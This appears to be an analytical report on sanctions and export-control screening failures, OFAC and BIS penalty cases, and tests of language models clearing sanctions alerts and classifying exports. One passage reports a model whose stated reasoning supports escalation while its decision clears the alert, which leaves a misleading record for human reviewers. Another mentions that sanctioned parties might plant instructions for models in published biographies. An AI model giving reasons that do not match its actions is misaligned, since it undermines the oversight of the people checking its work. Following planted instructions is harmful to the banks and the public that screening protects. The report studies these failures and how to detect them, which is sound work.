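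The customer care employee was on the phone with a caller and saw no explanation for the suspension, so lifting it was an understandable mistake. American Express has since created a suspension code that nobody can remove without approval from its sanctions team. Testing only how well reviewers judge alerts would miss this kind of failure, because the reviewers had already reached the right answer.

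### When no alert reaches a reviewer

TD Bank's other case involved no alerts. Between December 2016 and August 2018, the bank maintained nine accounts for five employees of North Korea's mission to the United Nations without the required licence. The employees opened all nine accounts with North Korean passports, but bank staff often recorded the customer's country as Korea or South Korea, or left the citizenship field blank. The bank also relied on a vendor's list of politically exposed persons (people whose public positions call for extra checks), which left out government employees of sanctioned countries.

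The fault was in the data, and the branch employee holding the passport was best placed to prevent it. OFAC held that TD Bank had reason to know from the passports who its customers were, even though the screening software had flagged nobody. The bank paid $105,239 for this matter, more than ten times what it paid for the four dismissed alerts, mainly because much more money had passed through the accounts.

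The chipmaker GlobalFoundries had a similar problem with a single field in an order system. It makes silicon wafers and often sends them directly to another firm that tests and packages them for the customer. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), a Chinese customer asked in February 2020 for its wafers to go to a packaging firm called SJ Semiconductor. GlobalFoundries' procedures required staff to enter the packaging firm as the "ship to" party, but somebody entered the customer instead. The screening software checked the "sold to" and "ship to" parties but not the address field, which contained SJ Semiconductor's name.

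The mistake did no harm at first because SJ Semiconductor was not on any list. In December 2020 the US government added it to the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US items. GlobalFoundries then sent it 74 shipments worth about $17.1 million without a licence between February 2021 and October 2022.

A second customer used the same packaging firm, and staff had filled in the field correctly for that customer. The software blocked those shipments until BIS granted a licence. For more than a year, GlobalFoundries therefore had a licence to ship one customer's wafers to SJ Semiconductor while it shipped another's there illegally. The illegal shipments raised no alert, so adding reviewers to the alert queue would not have helped. But once the software had blocked the first shipment, staff could have searched every field of all open orders for SJ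 Semiconductor's name, which should have revealed the other customer's orders. An auditor comparing shipping labels with screened parties could also have found them.

GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments in 2023. BIS (2024) imposed a "mitigated" penalty of $500,000, citing the disclosure and the company's cooperation.

Automation can also create the transaction that screening should stop. In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay $11.7 million over 475 apparent violations with four separate causes. One cause began in 2021, when the bank automated its choice of intermediary banks for cross-border payments, as described in Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a sanctions blog post. The software picked the intermediaries from a vendor's directory, and screening happened only after it had generated the payment details. In March 2022, the bank learned that the directory included Russian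 banks that OFAC had blocked.

The brokerage TradeStation had two tiers of technology for blocking users by location, but control failures let customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea use its investment services for a year, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Having two tiers did not remove the need to check that both were working.

### A late search on a new name

Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a Californian freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, screened a Chinese supplier too late and too narrowly. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) summarises the release OFAC published that day. In May 2023 OFAC had sanctioned Youli, a supplier of pill presses, and listed its name, phone number and email address. Youli then changed its name but kept the same phone number and email address.

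That August, a US maker of food supplements hired Pegasus to help it buy and import a $5,950 sugar-packet filling machine from Youli. In September, Pegasus emailed shipping instructions to the listed email address. The shipping documents it received back showed the new name and the listed phone number. Pegasus had already broken the rules by arranging the shipment when it screened the supplier, just before the machine left China. An employee searched only for the new name and found no match, although company policy also called for checking addresses, emails and phone numbers.

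Timing was one fault, because the written procedure did not specify when to screen. The incomplete search mattered at least as much, because an earlier search on the new name would also have found no match. It led to an error of omission, in which the employee took the lack of a match as clearance. The software may have worked as designed, since the only name it received was not on the list.

Pegasus then ignored a correct warning. US customs officers detained the machine in November 2023 and sent a notice naming OFAC as the responsible agency. Pegasus did not investigate and paid the import duties about a week later. When OFAC sent a subpoena listing Youli's names, phone number and email address, Pegasus certified that it had no relevant information. It corrected this answer six months later.

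OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists four apparent violations for the dealings with Youli and six for the incomplete answer to the subpoena. OFAC considered Pegasus reckless for failing to screen the details it held and to look into the detention. It gave Pegasus credit for extensive remedial measures and a promise of enhanced reporting. The case settled for $175,015, nearly thirty times the price of the machine, which OFAC accepted was for legitimate commercial use.

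Another forwarder, Fracht, had settled for $1.6 million a year earlier. OFAC (2025) found that Fracht did not follow its own compliance procedures when it hired a blocked Venezuelan state airline to carry goods to Argentina.

### Nine orders that people did review

Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, had a policy of reviewing all dealings that involved Russia. Its US-led compliance team screened each of the nine orders in question but still let the equipment go to a missile manufacturer.

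*October 27, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) describes a case that began in March 2018, when Extreme's Russian subsidiary bought a set of customer contracts from another business. One contract named MMZA, a Moscow defence manufacturer, as the end user. MMZA was majority-owned by Almaz-Antey, a state-owned arms company that OFAC had sanctioned in 2014, so it was also sanctioned under the 50 percent rule. Extreme's compliance team reviewed the purchase agreement, including this contract, but did not discover who owned MMZA. Searching the sanctions list for MMZA's name would have found nothing, because the US government did not list it by name until June 2022. The fault at this stage therefore lay partly in the data and partly with the people who did not look beyond it.

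The nine later orders named a different Russian company as the end user. The subsidiary's staff had entered that company in Extreme's customer database and told MMZA's employees to register on the customer portal under its name. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), a law firm's note on the parallel criminal case, reports the Justice Department's allegation that certain employees in Russia hid the real customer from the compliance team.

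The deception was careless, though. Seven of the nine orders gave MMZA's email addresses or its Moscow office as the destination. In October and November 2020, reviewers asked the distributor for the end user's website, and both times it sent MMZA's. The reviewers noticed the apparent military ties and raised them. The distributor asked Extreme's Russian subsidiary for advice, then told the reviewers it had made a mistake, gave them another website and suggested filing an end-user statement. The reviewers accepted the statement and approved the orders. Extreme's controls also put the MMZA employees' portal registrations on hold, but staff approved them, including one for a person who had never answered the company's questions.

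The reviewers noticed a red flag and asked a sensible question, but they accepted the answer from people who wanted the sale to go through. They were not deferring to a machine. Independent ownership research, or a rule that the sales channel cannot resolve a doubt about its own customer, would have helped more than another screening program.

OFAC classed the case as egregious, its category for the most serious conduct. Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026) lists the factors OFAC counted against Extreme as recklessness, awareness of the conduct and harm to US policy, and those in its favour as the company's sanctions history and compliance improvements. Extreme agreed to pay $1,529,685, and its fine in the criminal case covers part of that amount.

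### Why "the software cleared it" is no defence

The U.S. Department of the Treasury warns that civil liability can be strict, so a company that relied in good faith on a clean screening result has still committed a violation if the customer was under sanctions. OFAC considers how careful the company was and what it knew when it later decides whether to penalise the company and how much it should pay. The clean result may help to show care at that stage.

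OFAC warns on the page for *Sanctions List Search*, its free tool for scoring name matches, that using the tool does not limit liability for anything a person does in reliance on it. Similarly, BIS attributed GlobalFoundries' shipments to a data-entry error but still charged the company with 74 violations.

Under its penalty guidelines, OFAC sets a starting figure based on whether the case is egregious and whether the company voluntarily disclosed it, then adjusts that figure for aggravating and mitigating factors. OFAC is moving its penalty procedures into a single set of regulations, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026).

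| Case | Main fault | Egregious? | Voluntarily disclosed? | Starting figure | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank, listed customer | Human decision | No | Yes | $17,757 (half the transaction value) | $9,766 |
| TD Bank, North Korean accounts | Data | No | Yes | $191,343 (half the transaction value) | $105,239 |
| American Express, 2022 | Human decision | No | No | $574,000 (from a schedule) | $430,500 |
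| Pegasus | Timing and human decision | No | No | $205,900 (from a schedule) | $175,015 |
| Extreme Networks | Human decision and ownership data | Yes | Yes | $1,699,650 (half the legal maximum) | $1,529,685 |

The size of these penalties had little to do with the number of mistakes. TD Bank's reviewers wrongly dismissed four alerts over four years, and the bank paid less than $10,000. American Express paid 44 times as much after an analyst closed one alert and the account kept operating for two more months. That account had handled about four times as much money, but disclosure made a larger difference. If American Express had voluntarily disclosed the matter, the starting figure for its penalty would have been about $77,600 instead of $574,000.

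This gives companies a financial reason to re-examine alerts that their reviewers have cleared. Rechecking a sample of closed high-confidence alerts would probably have exposed both banks' errors much sooner. The incentive is imperfect because a company that reports a violation may pay a penalty for something OFAC would never have discovered. A company that waits also risks losing the credit. Extreme reported to the Justice Department in October 2022, days before a journalist published the story, and Morrison Foerster notes that prosecutors considered this too late to count as voluntary disclosure under their policy. OFAC did treat the case as voluntarily disclosed.

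An alert can also count against a company if its staff dismiss it. OFAC's main evidence that TD Bank had been careless was that the bank's software had correctly flagged Lopez and staff had dismissed the alerts. Generating fewer alerts does not protect a company, because OFAC also considers the information the company held, such as the North Korean passports in the customers' files and Youli's phone number on the shipping documents.

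The matching software did not miss any listed name it received in recognisable form in the five settlements in the table. At TD Bank, it matched names five times despite a missing middle name. This may reflect which cases come to light more than how good the software is, because a program that fails to match a misspelled name leaves no record for the company to find. Still, buying a better matching program would not fix the failures that led to these penalties.

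### Larger export penalties in 2026

Penalties for export violations can be far higher than those in the sanctions cases above. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay more than $252 million for 56 shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, describes the penalty as the legal maximum and the second-highest in BIS's history. The company must also carry out two internal audits and could lose its export privileges if it breaks the settlement's terms.

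The maximum penalty for each export violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS charged Applied Materials the maximum, twice the value of its shipments, which were worth about $126 million. By the same formula, the maximum for GlobalFoundries' 74 shipments would be about $48.5 million, using the 2024 fixed sum of $364,992 per violation, and the company paid roughly 1 percent of that.

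Companies can also be penalised over low-technology goods. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* discusses a settlement with the engineering company Exyte over items that were used to build a chip factory and reached SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. The items were classified as EAR99, a category for ordinary goods that usually need no licence. They do need one when the recipient is on the Entity List, so a reviewer who clears an alert because the product is harmless is applying the wrong rule. Exyte's voluntary disclosure helped reduce its penalty.

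The maximum penalty rises with the value of the goods, so a reviewer who wants to limit penalties should escalate a $5 million order on weaker evidence than a $5,000 one. Reviewers will also have less official help than before with doubtful sanctions matches, because OFAC now leaves companies to judge them.

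## AI systems tested on sanctions alerts and export classification

Companies are now trying large language models on first-level review, the work in which analysts at TD Bank and American Express dismissed correct alerts. The sanctions-data provider OpenSanctions reports in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) that some of its customers already use the models to sort alerts, although most compliance teams are still deciding whether to use them. In published tests, the models usually send far fewer innocent customers to senior reviewers than simple rules do, but they also clear some people who are on sanctions lists.

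### A test with known answers

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), by an employee of a Turkish bank, reports the most informative public test. Huyut pre-registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models. All 12,200 customers in the experiment were invented. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists and 11,000 were innocent.

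The listed customers' names were written as a Turkish bank might record them, with Abd al-Rahman becoming Abdurrahman, for example. Other names had typing errors or a different word order. Half of the listed customers had birth dates that matched the list, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month or a year off by one. The innocent customers included namesakes born at least five years earlier or later, and people who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking family name.

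A screening program compared the spelling of each customer's name with the lists and raised 5,823 alerts. Huyut then added a second method, which turns each name into a set of numbers to find similar names, even in different alphabets. This brought the total to 7,383 alerts.

A 291-word policy allowed the reviewer to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the person on the list. The evidence had to be either a birth date that conflicted with every date in the list entry or a truly different name. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count. The reviewer had to escalate all other alerts.

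Three open models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers, applied this policy to one alert at a time. For each alert, they had to assess the name and the birth date, make a decision and give a reason. Huyut compared them with three fixed rules. The first escalated every alert, and the second escalated only exact birth-date matches. The third, the policy rule, cleared alerts with conflicting birth dates and escalated the rest. The table covers the alerts from the spelling comparison, and its last column leaves out 20 listed customers whom Huyut had generated incorrectly.

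| Method | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 with alerts | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 1,653 | 0 |
| Exact birth date only | 24.4 | 298 | about half |
| Policy rule | 24.4 | 298 | 0 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 206 | 21 (1.9%) |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 86 | 24 (2.2%) |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 7 | 17 (1.6%) |

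The models did better than the policy rule on innocent customers because they could judge names. When a customer shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname, the rule could not clear the alert. Gemma cleared nearly all of these customers and made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the other two models.

The screening program missed more listed people than any of the models did. For 83 of the 1,200, the spelling comparison produced no alert on the right list entry, so no reviewer, human or AI, could have caught them. The spelling comparison found every exact name but only 69 percent of Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. The second method raised that to 74 percent. A bank with many customers whose names are spelled this way would gain more from improving the matching than from improving the reviewer.

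### Twenty-one faulty customers

A model passed the registered safety test if its miss rate was within 2 percentage points of the policy rule's. All three models passed. The rule apparently missed 1.8 percent of the listed people, and the models between 1.5 and 2.2 percent.

But the rule should not have missed anyone, because it cleared an alert only when the birth dates conflicted, and Huyut had meant to give no listed customer a conflicting date. Tracing the rule's misses led to a bug in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day. If the result was 0 or above 28, it used the 18th instead. A person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict because both digits differ.

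The bug affected 21 listed customers, 20 of whom had triggered an alert on their own list entry. The rule cleared them, as the policy required, but the scoring counted each one as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of them, which broke the policy but was scored as correct.

Without those customers, the rule missed no listed people and the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 percent of them. The upper ends of the confidence intervals for the difference were 2.5 to 3.2 points, above the 2-point limit, so the test no longer shows that the models are safe enough. The lower ends were all above zero, which is good evidence that the models missed more people than the rule. The correction also removed the models' apparent advantage over the rule in catching listed people on the larger set of 7,383 alerts.

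The rule's perfect score follows from how Huyut built the test. Real sanctions lists can contain wrong birth dates, and a sanctioned customer can supply a false one, and in either case the rule would clear the alert. The experiment also included no human analysts, so it cannot show whether a 2 percent miss rate is better or worse than that of a bank's staff.

Whether 2 percent is tolerable also depends on how rare true alerts are. About 40 percent of the customers with alerts in this test were on a sanctions list, a far higher share than at a real bank. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 10 of them true, the policy rule would escalate about 1,800 false alerts at Huyut's rates and gemma about 42, assuming each customer raises one alert. At $50 per escalation, using gemma instead of the rule would save about $88,000. Gemma would wrongly clear about one true alert in every 65,000 alerts.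 If each miss led to one maximum penalty of $377,700, the expected cost would be about $58,500 per 10,000 alerts.

The model is slightly cheaper on those figures. But a customer whom the bank has wrongly cleared can keep making transactions, and each may be a separate violation. The American Express cardholder made 214 transactions. If each missed customer leads to even two violations, the rule is cheaper. The estimate also depends on Huyut's invented mix of innocent customers, which determines how many alerts a rule can clear by birth date alone.

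In a real bank, the models may have an advantage over human reviewers, who learn from experience to expect false positives. The models received each alert separately, with no record of the thousands before it, so they could not develop that expectation.

### How each model failed

Deepseek missed 21 listed people, 20 of whom had a small date discrepancy. It usually labelled the discrepancy a conflict, contrary to the policy. In 11 of its 17 misses, Gemma treated a typing error or changed word order as a different name.

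Qwen's failure is the most awkward for reviewers. In 17 of its 24 misses, it cleared the alert even though its own assessment of the name and date warranted escalation. A reviewer who read only the reason would find a correct analysis and might well approve the clearance. The students in Berlin who opened the right readings without taking them in left an equally convincing record.

A simple program can catch this failure by comparing the model's assessments with its decision and blocking any alert where they conflict. Huyut also proposes having a program compare the dates, so that the model judges only the name. Based on the causes of the misses, the two controls together would have left deepseek with three misses, qwen with one and gemma with eleven. But nobody has tested the combination, and a model may judge names differently when that is its only task.

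### Why other tests look more favourable

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, deciding whether two records describe the same person or organisation. The dataset contains 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources. Analysts at OpenSanctions judged about two thirds of the pairs, and software derived the rest from those judgments.

The best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent, but it found 99.4 percent of the real matches, more than nearly all of the language models did.

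Per 10,000 pairs, the rule missed about 40 real matches, GPT-4o about 70 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 610. The rule wrongly matched about 1,410 pairs, compared with 90 for GPT-4o and 60 for Claude. Missing a real match is the more serious error in sanctions work, but F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, so Claude scores higher than the rule despite missing about fifteen times as many real matches.

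Smith and colleagues attribute most of the models' misses to names written in different alphabets and to trivial differences, such as a birth date that is off by one. They told the models to look for contradictions, which probably encouraged the second kind of mistake. Deepseek made the same kind of mistake in Huyut's test, despite a policy that ruled it out.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, found no such trade-off. Language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best conventional name-matching program and detected 11 percent more real matches. The results seem to differ largely because of how strict the conventional programs were. OpenSanctions had set its own matcher to miss almost no real matches, while Allen and Hatfield required a minimum score of between 80 and 95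 out of 100, and at the stricter settings the program missed many.

A company with a strict matching program may therefore reduce both kinds of error by adding a language model. A company whose program is already lenient should expect fewer false positives and a few more misses. The Federal Reserve test was also easier because it used organisation names and street addresses from ten countries, all in the Roman alphabet, and left out the names of individuals because so many are transliterations.

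### Rechecking the alerts a model clears

Huyut argues that the samples people review should come from the alerts a model clears, rather than the escalated alerts that compliance departments naturally concentrate on because those need a decision. If a bank treats clearing as an automated due diligence decision, an EU rule on meaningful human intervention may apply from July 2027. The practical argument is stronger than this legal one. Excluding the faulty cases, gemma escalated 1,080 listed people and 7 innocent people. Someone who reviewed every escalation would have found those 7 harmless mistakes but none of the 17 listed people gemma had cleared.

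Random sampling of cleared alerts can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a model clears 10,000 alerts and 5 of those decisions are wrong. A random 5 percent sample contains 500 alerts, and each wrong decision has a 95 percent chance of falling outside it. The chance that all five fall outside it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the sample has about a 23 percent chance of containing at least one error.

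That assumes the person rechecking the sample recognises every error. If they recognise 44 percent, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the probability of finding at least one falls to about 11 percent. Even a perfect checker would have to recheck about 4,500 of the 10,000 alerts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, which would use up much of the labour the model saved.

A clean sample is also weak evidence. If a perfect checker finds no errors among the 500 alerts, the full 10,000 could still plausibly contain as many as 60. Repeated sampling eventually reveals that a problem exists, but it misses most of the errors. With 10,000 new alerts and 5 wrong decisions every month, a year of 5 percent samples has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision, but on average it would include only 3 of the year's 60.

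A company can find more mistakes by sampling where they are likely. In Huyut's test, gemma cleared about 1,660 customers, and 17 of them, or roughly one in 100, were on a list. All 17 were among the 310 or so cleared customers whose birth dates did not conflict with the list entry. A computer can easily pick out that group, and a sample from it would include a listed person about once in every 18 records.

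The best place to look for misses depends on the model. Rechecking only the cleared alerts with small date discrepancies would have found 20 of deepseek's 21 misses but 9 of qwen's 24. A vendor's update could change the pattern, so a company still needs some random sampling to catch failures nobody predicted.

Another way to choose cases for human review is to pick those on which two models disagree. OpenSanctions does this when merging duplicate records in its own database. One model proposes a decision, and another is instructed to look for reasons not to trust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician, but the second found that the records placed him in the delegations of different provinces.

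This arrangement fails when both models make the same mistake, because nobody reviews the cases where they agree. Names in unfamiliar alphabets are an obvious risk. OpenSanctions also warns that somebody could plant instructions to a model in a published biography. A sanctioned customer would have good reason to try this, and two models reading the same text might both follow the instructions.

Planting known true matches among the alerts is the best way to find out how many true matches a model wrongly clears, and it can also measure human reviewers. If a model escalated every one of 150 planted matches, its miss rate on similar cases would probably be below 2 percent. Learning that from random samples of real alerts could take years, because so few are true matches.

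The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tests sanctions screening software by having firms run an artificial dataset through their systems, according to the trade body UK Finance. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that the systems identified the sanctioned party in 90 percent of exact-match alerts but only 75 percent where the name varied slightly. These figures measure the software's matching, not how reviewers handle the alerts. The law firm Macfarlanes lists periodic testing of alert investigations among the FCA's examples of good practice. A planted case can test both the software and the reviewers if the company follows it through to the final decision.

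The person writing the planted cases can get them wrong, as Huyut did. Two of the faulty customers were already in the pilot, where they raised the policy rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8 percent, but Huyut did not investigate at the time. Running a simple rule with a known correct result on every planted set is an easy check, provided somebody investigates when the result is off.

### A vendor's 99 percent

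Exporters face much the same task when they screen customers and suppliers. *Applying AI to Restricted Party Screening for Export Compliance* describes a much larger test, a pilot at a Fortune 500 manufacturer. Its author, Ansel, is the chief AI officer of KYG Trade, which sells the system. The system reviewed 3,695 alerts from the manufacturer's screening software in a first round and 58,919 in a second, which also included questions about who owned the companies. Ansel reports about 99 percent accuracy in both rounds. People had to confirm fewer than 1 percent of the decisions in the first round and fewer than half a percent in the second.

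An error rate of 1 percent on 62,614 alerts is about 626 errors. The case study does not break these down into true matches that the system cleared and false matches that it flagged. It mentions that the system confirmed some true matches but does not give the total number of true matches. If one alert in a thousand was a true match, clearing every alert would have produced about 63 errors, far fewer than the system made.

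The figures for human confirmation imply that people confirmed at most about 330 decisions. Even if all of those had been errors, nearly 300 more errors would have remained among the decisions that nobody confirmed. Some or all of these may have been harmless false positives, but a manufacturer would need to know how many were before deciding whether to buy the system.

Ansel describes two useful features: the system records a plain-language reason for each decision, and the company can set how confident the system must be before it acts without a person. But qwen's misses show that a model can give a good reason and still make a bad decision. The system also learned from past decisions by expert reviewers and looks up relevant precedents. If a company's reviewers had repeatedly dismissed a correct alert, as TD Bank's did, the system could use those dismissals as precedents for clearing the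 next one.

### Deciding whether an item is controlled

Screening a name means determining whether the customer is the listed person, a question of fact that a passport number can usually settle. Export classification, which determines whether an item or technology falls under an entry on a government control list, requires more judgment. Entries often depend on technical thresholds that a product description may not mention. Definitions and exemptions may be in other parts of the rules, and experts can disagree about borderline cases.

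In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (2025), Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, both now old models, on export control screening at the University of Liverpool. They took 50 descriptions of publicly funded UK research projects, and a university compliance officer judged whether each project should be subject to export control. The models answered the same question under various instructions, producing over 1,400 outputs.

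With simple instructions, ChatGPT-4o's classifications matched the officer's 73 percent of the time and LLaMA's 70 percent. ChatGPT-4o identified 83 percent of the controlled projects and LLaMA 87 percent, but more than four in ten of the projects they flagged were not controlled. Giving them the UK's control list barely changed their accuracy.

A step-by-step procedure based on the university's own process helped much more. The model first had to check whether anything would leave the UK, including through overseas collaborators or students. It then considered possible military use, US controls, the UK list and sanctioned partners, and finally exemptions such as basic scientific research. Accuracy rose to 86 percent for ChatGPT-4o and 84 percent for LLaMA. ChatGPT-4o identified 87.5 percent of the controlled projects and LLaMA 93.75 percent. These appear to be 14 and 15 out of 16, so one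 different answer would change either figure by about six points. Expert feedback on the models' answers about these same projects also shaped the procedure, so results on new projects could be worse.

Alotaibi and colleagues also asked the models to reconsider their wrong answers. ChatGPT-4o corrected 4 of 11. LLaMA corrected none and wrongly changed some other answers to "not controlled". A compliance officer would not know in advance which answers were wrong, and asking a model to reconsider all of them could change correct ones.

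ChatGPT-4o's confidence would not have helped the officer find the difficult cases. On projects that the expert had marked as ambiguous, its average confidence was between 82 and 92 percent. High confidence on questions without a clear answer suggests poor calibration, although Alotaibi and colleagues take the stability of these figures as a sign of good calibration. A system that sent only low-confidence decisions to a person would probably have left these unreviewed.

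In another test, the researchers added a foreign partner to a project that both models had classified as uncontrolled. Adding the University of Amsterdam changed nothing, but adding King Saud University in Saudi Arabia led both models to classify the project as controlled. Alotaibi and colleagues call this bias. A partner's country can legitimately affect whether an export needs a licence, so the changed result may still be a valid reason to ask for advice. The models' explanations are harder to defend, because they attributed military uses to the technology itself, although its description had not changed. A reviewer should be able to see whether a model's result is based on the technology or on the partner's country.

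More recent models may be much better at this. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an informal trial of Claude Opus 4.8 on US export classifications. The model combined definitions from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and identified an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a picture. It also sometimes took hints from the question, such as noticing that the details provided were exactly those needed for one entry on the list. Real product documents contain a lot of irrelevant information, so IAPS recommends using them in a proper benchmark, along with rare and ambiguous items.

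IAPS doubts that human review can make an unreliable classifier useful. It argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves labour only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer and can work without review. This seems too strong when the model returns a specific entry, because a reviewer can compare the product's data sheet with that entry's thresholds more quickly than they could search the whole list. When the model returns no entry, IAPS is probably right, because the reviewer has to search the whole list for one the model missed.

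## The people who must sign for exports and customs entries

The analysts who dismissed alerts at TD Bank and American Express did not hold legally defined positions. For some filings, however, US and German rules specify who must take responsibility, and US customs law reserves certain import work for licensed brokers. These rules establish who the person is and, for exports, what that person may refuse, but they do much less to limit the person's caseload.

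### The empowered official in US arms exports

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control exports of weapons and other military items. A company applying for a licence under them needs an "empowered official" to sign the application, and section 120.67 sets four conditions for the role.

The official must be a direct employee with authority over policy or management, so an outside consultant cannot serve. The company must authorise the official in writing to sign applications, and the official must understand the export control laws and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking the arms export rules. The official must also have independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, to verify that it is legal and that the application is accurate, and to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse" (current regulations,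 as reproduced by CustomsMobile).

Suppose an AI agent drafts an application to export pumps for warships and describes the buyer as a friendly country's naval shipyard. The empowered official can ask for the contract, find out who owns the shipyard and decline to sign. By definition, an empowered official must be free to refuse without reprisal, so an employee whom the sales director can punish for refusing does not qualify. In practice, though, it would be hard to trace a missed promotion to a refusal.

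The official signs applications and other requests for approval, and so may never see a shipment that nobody thought needed approval. If a data-entry mistake like GlobalFoundries' happened with weapons parts, a rule about who signs applications would not catch it. The definition also doesn't limit workload. An official who signs 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and checking the ownership of one shipyard could take a whole morning.

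### Germany's export control officer

Germany places the responsibility higher in the company. Before applying for a licence to export listed goods, a company must name an *Ausfuhrverantwortlicher*, or chief export control officer, to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). Under *Firmeninterne Exportkontrolle*, BAFA's leaflet on companies' internal controls, the officer must be a board member, a managing director or a partner entitled to represent the company. A *Prokura*, a registered power to sign on the company's behalf, is not enough. If several people run the company, it must choose the one whose duties include the shipments that need licences.

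The officer is personally responsible for compliance and cannot plead ignorance or misunderstanding of the rules. For most applications, the officer can let someone else sign by filing a declaration, valid for one year, that accepts responsibility for them. The officer may therefore be responsible for an application they have never read. Only applications under the War Weapons Control Act always need the officer's own signature.

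BAFA nevertheless relies heavily on the appointment. Its *Internal Compliance Programmes* (2018), an earlier English edition of the leaflet, says that for individual licences the agency generally treats the appointment as assurance that the company has proper controls, and does not review them unless something looks wrong. For global licences, which cover many goods and customers, BAFA examines the company's written procedures and then visits the company.

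If there are signs that the officer has committed more than a trivial violation, BAFA assesses the officer's reliability and can leave the company's licence applications undecided in the meantime. The law firm Oppenhoff points out in *Revision of the Principles on the Reliability of Exporters* that the company may then be unable to fulfil its contracts. This could harm a business that depends on licensed exports more than a fine would.

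The threat of personal blame probably does little to improve individual reviews, judging by the experiment in which pilots were told they would be accountable. A better reason to choose a board member is that they can hire another reviewer or pay for better customer data. BAFA makes the officer responsible for employing enough qualified staff, including at least one person for export control and an equally qualified deputy. It sets no maximum caseload, but it expects the company to base staffing on an analysis of its risks.

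The German officer has more control over resources than many US empowered officials, but also a stronger commercial interest in the sale, because the officer is also in charge of the shipments. To address this conflict, BAFA requires the export control staff who work under the officer to be as independent as possible, at least from sales.

### Who may stop and release a shipment

Most controlled civilian goods are "dual-use", meaning they also have military uses. US rules for these goods do not require an empowered official. BIS's advice on holding and releasing orders is only a recommendation, and companies generally design their own compliance programmes. The Commerce Department's older *Compliance Guidelines* acknowledge that such a programme cannot rule out violations.

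EU guidance on dual-use goods is similarly flexible. KPMG's *Internal compliance programmes for foreign trade controls* (2024) lists the guidance's seven core elements, including management commitment, training, transaction screening and audits. The EU's dual-use regulation requires companies that use global licences to have a compliance programme. For certified defence companies, a Commission recommendation reproduced in the legal database Lexaris advises that the responsible executive belong to the managing body. Austria is less demanding than Germany and also lets companies name someone in "another leading function" as the responsible officer, according to a form from its economy ministry, BMWET (2026).

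BAFA's current leaflet is much more specific about stopping and releasing shipments. It is not legally binding, but it separates minimum requirements from recommendations that a company may depart from if it has good reasons. Export control staff must have unrestricted authority to stop a shipment temporarily if it does not comply with the law, and must be able to report directly to the chief export control officer. The same staff may release the shipment once they have shown that it is legal or obtained a licence.

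In especially difficult cases, such as when it is doubtful that the buyer's stated use is plausible, the employee who stopped the shipment should not be the one to release it. The 2018 edition also let staff release shipments, but without this safeguard. A second person might have helped at Extreme Networks, where reviewers questioned a suspicious end user and then accepted the sales channel's explanation.

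The safeguard has a gap when a screening program puts an order on hold. Any employee who releases the order will not be the one who stopped it, so a single reviewer could satisfy the wording. BAFA gives the "four-eyes principle" as an example of how to organise the check, which suggests that it wants two people. A company with automated holds should therefore require two people to agree to release a difficult order, and have the software enforce this.

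BAFA also requires companies to rescreen everyone involved if more than five working days pass between the end of the export control check and delivery. This reduces the risk of missing a party who was added to a sanctions list while the goods were waiting.

BAFA's advice on software settings is more questionable. To spare reviewers from checking many irrelevant records, BAFA suggests that programs show only those in which both the first name and the surname match. It also reports that a minimum score of at least 80 percent has worked well in practice. But it names no upper limit, so a company could follow the advice with a setting as strict as those that missed many real matches in the Federal Reserve economists' test.

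### A customs ruling on an AI tool

The most explicit official position on AI in this field concerns imports. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) licenses customs brokers, who handle imports for other companies. Individuals must pass an exam to get a licence. The federal broker regulations, published online as eCFR's *Customs Brokers*, define "customs business" to include classifying and valuing goods, paying duties and preparing any part of a document intended for CBP in connection with these activities. An importer may do all this for its own goods without a licence.

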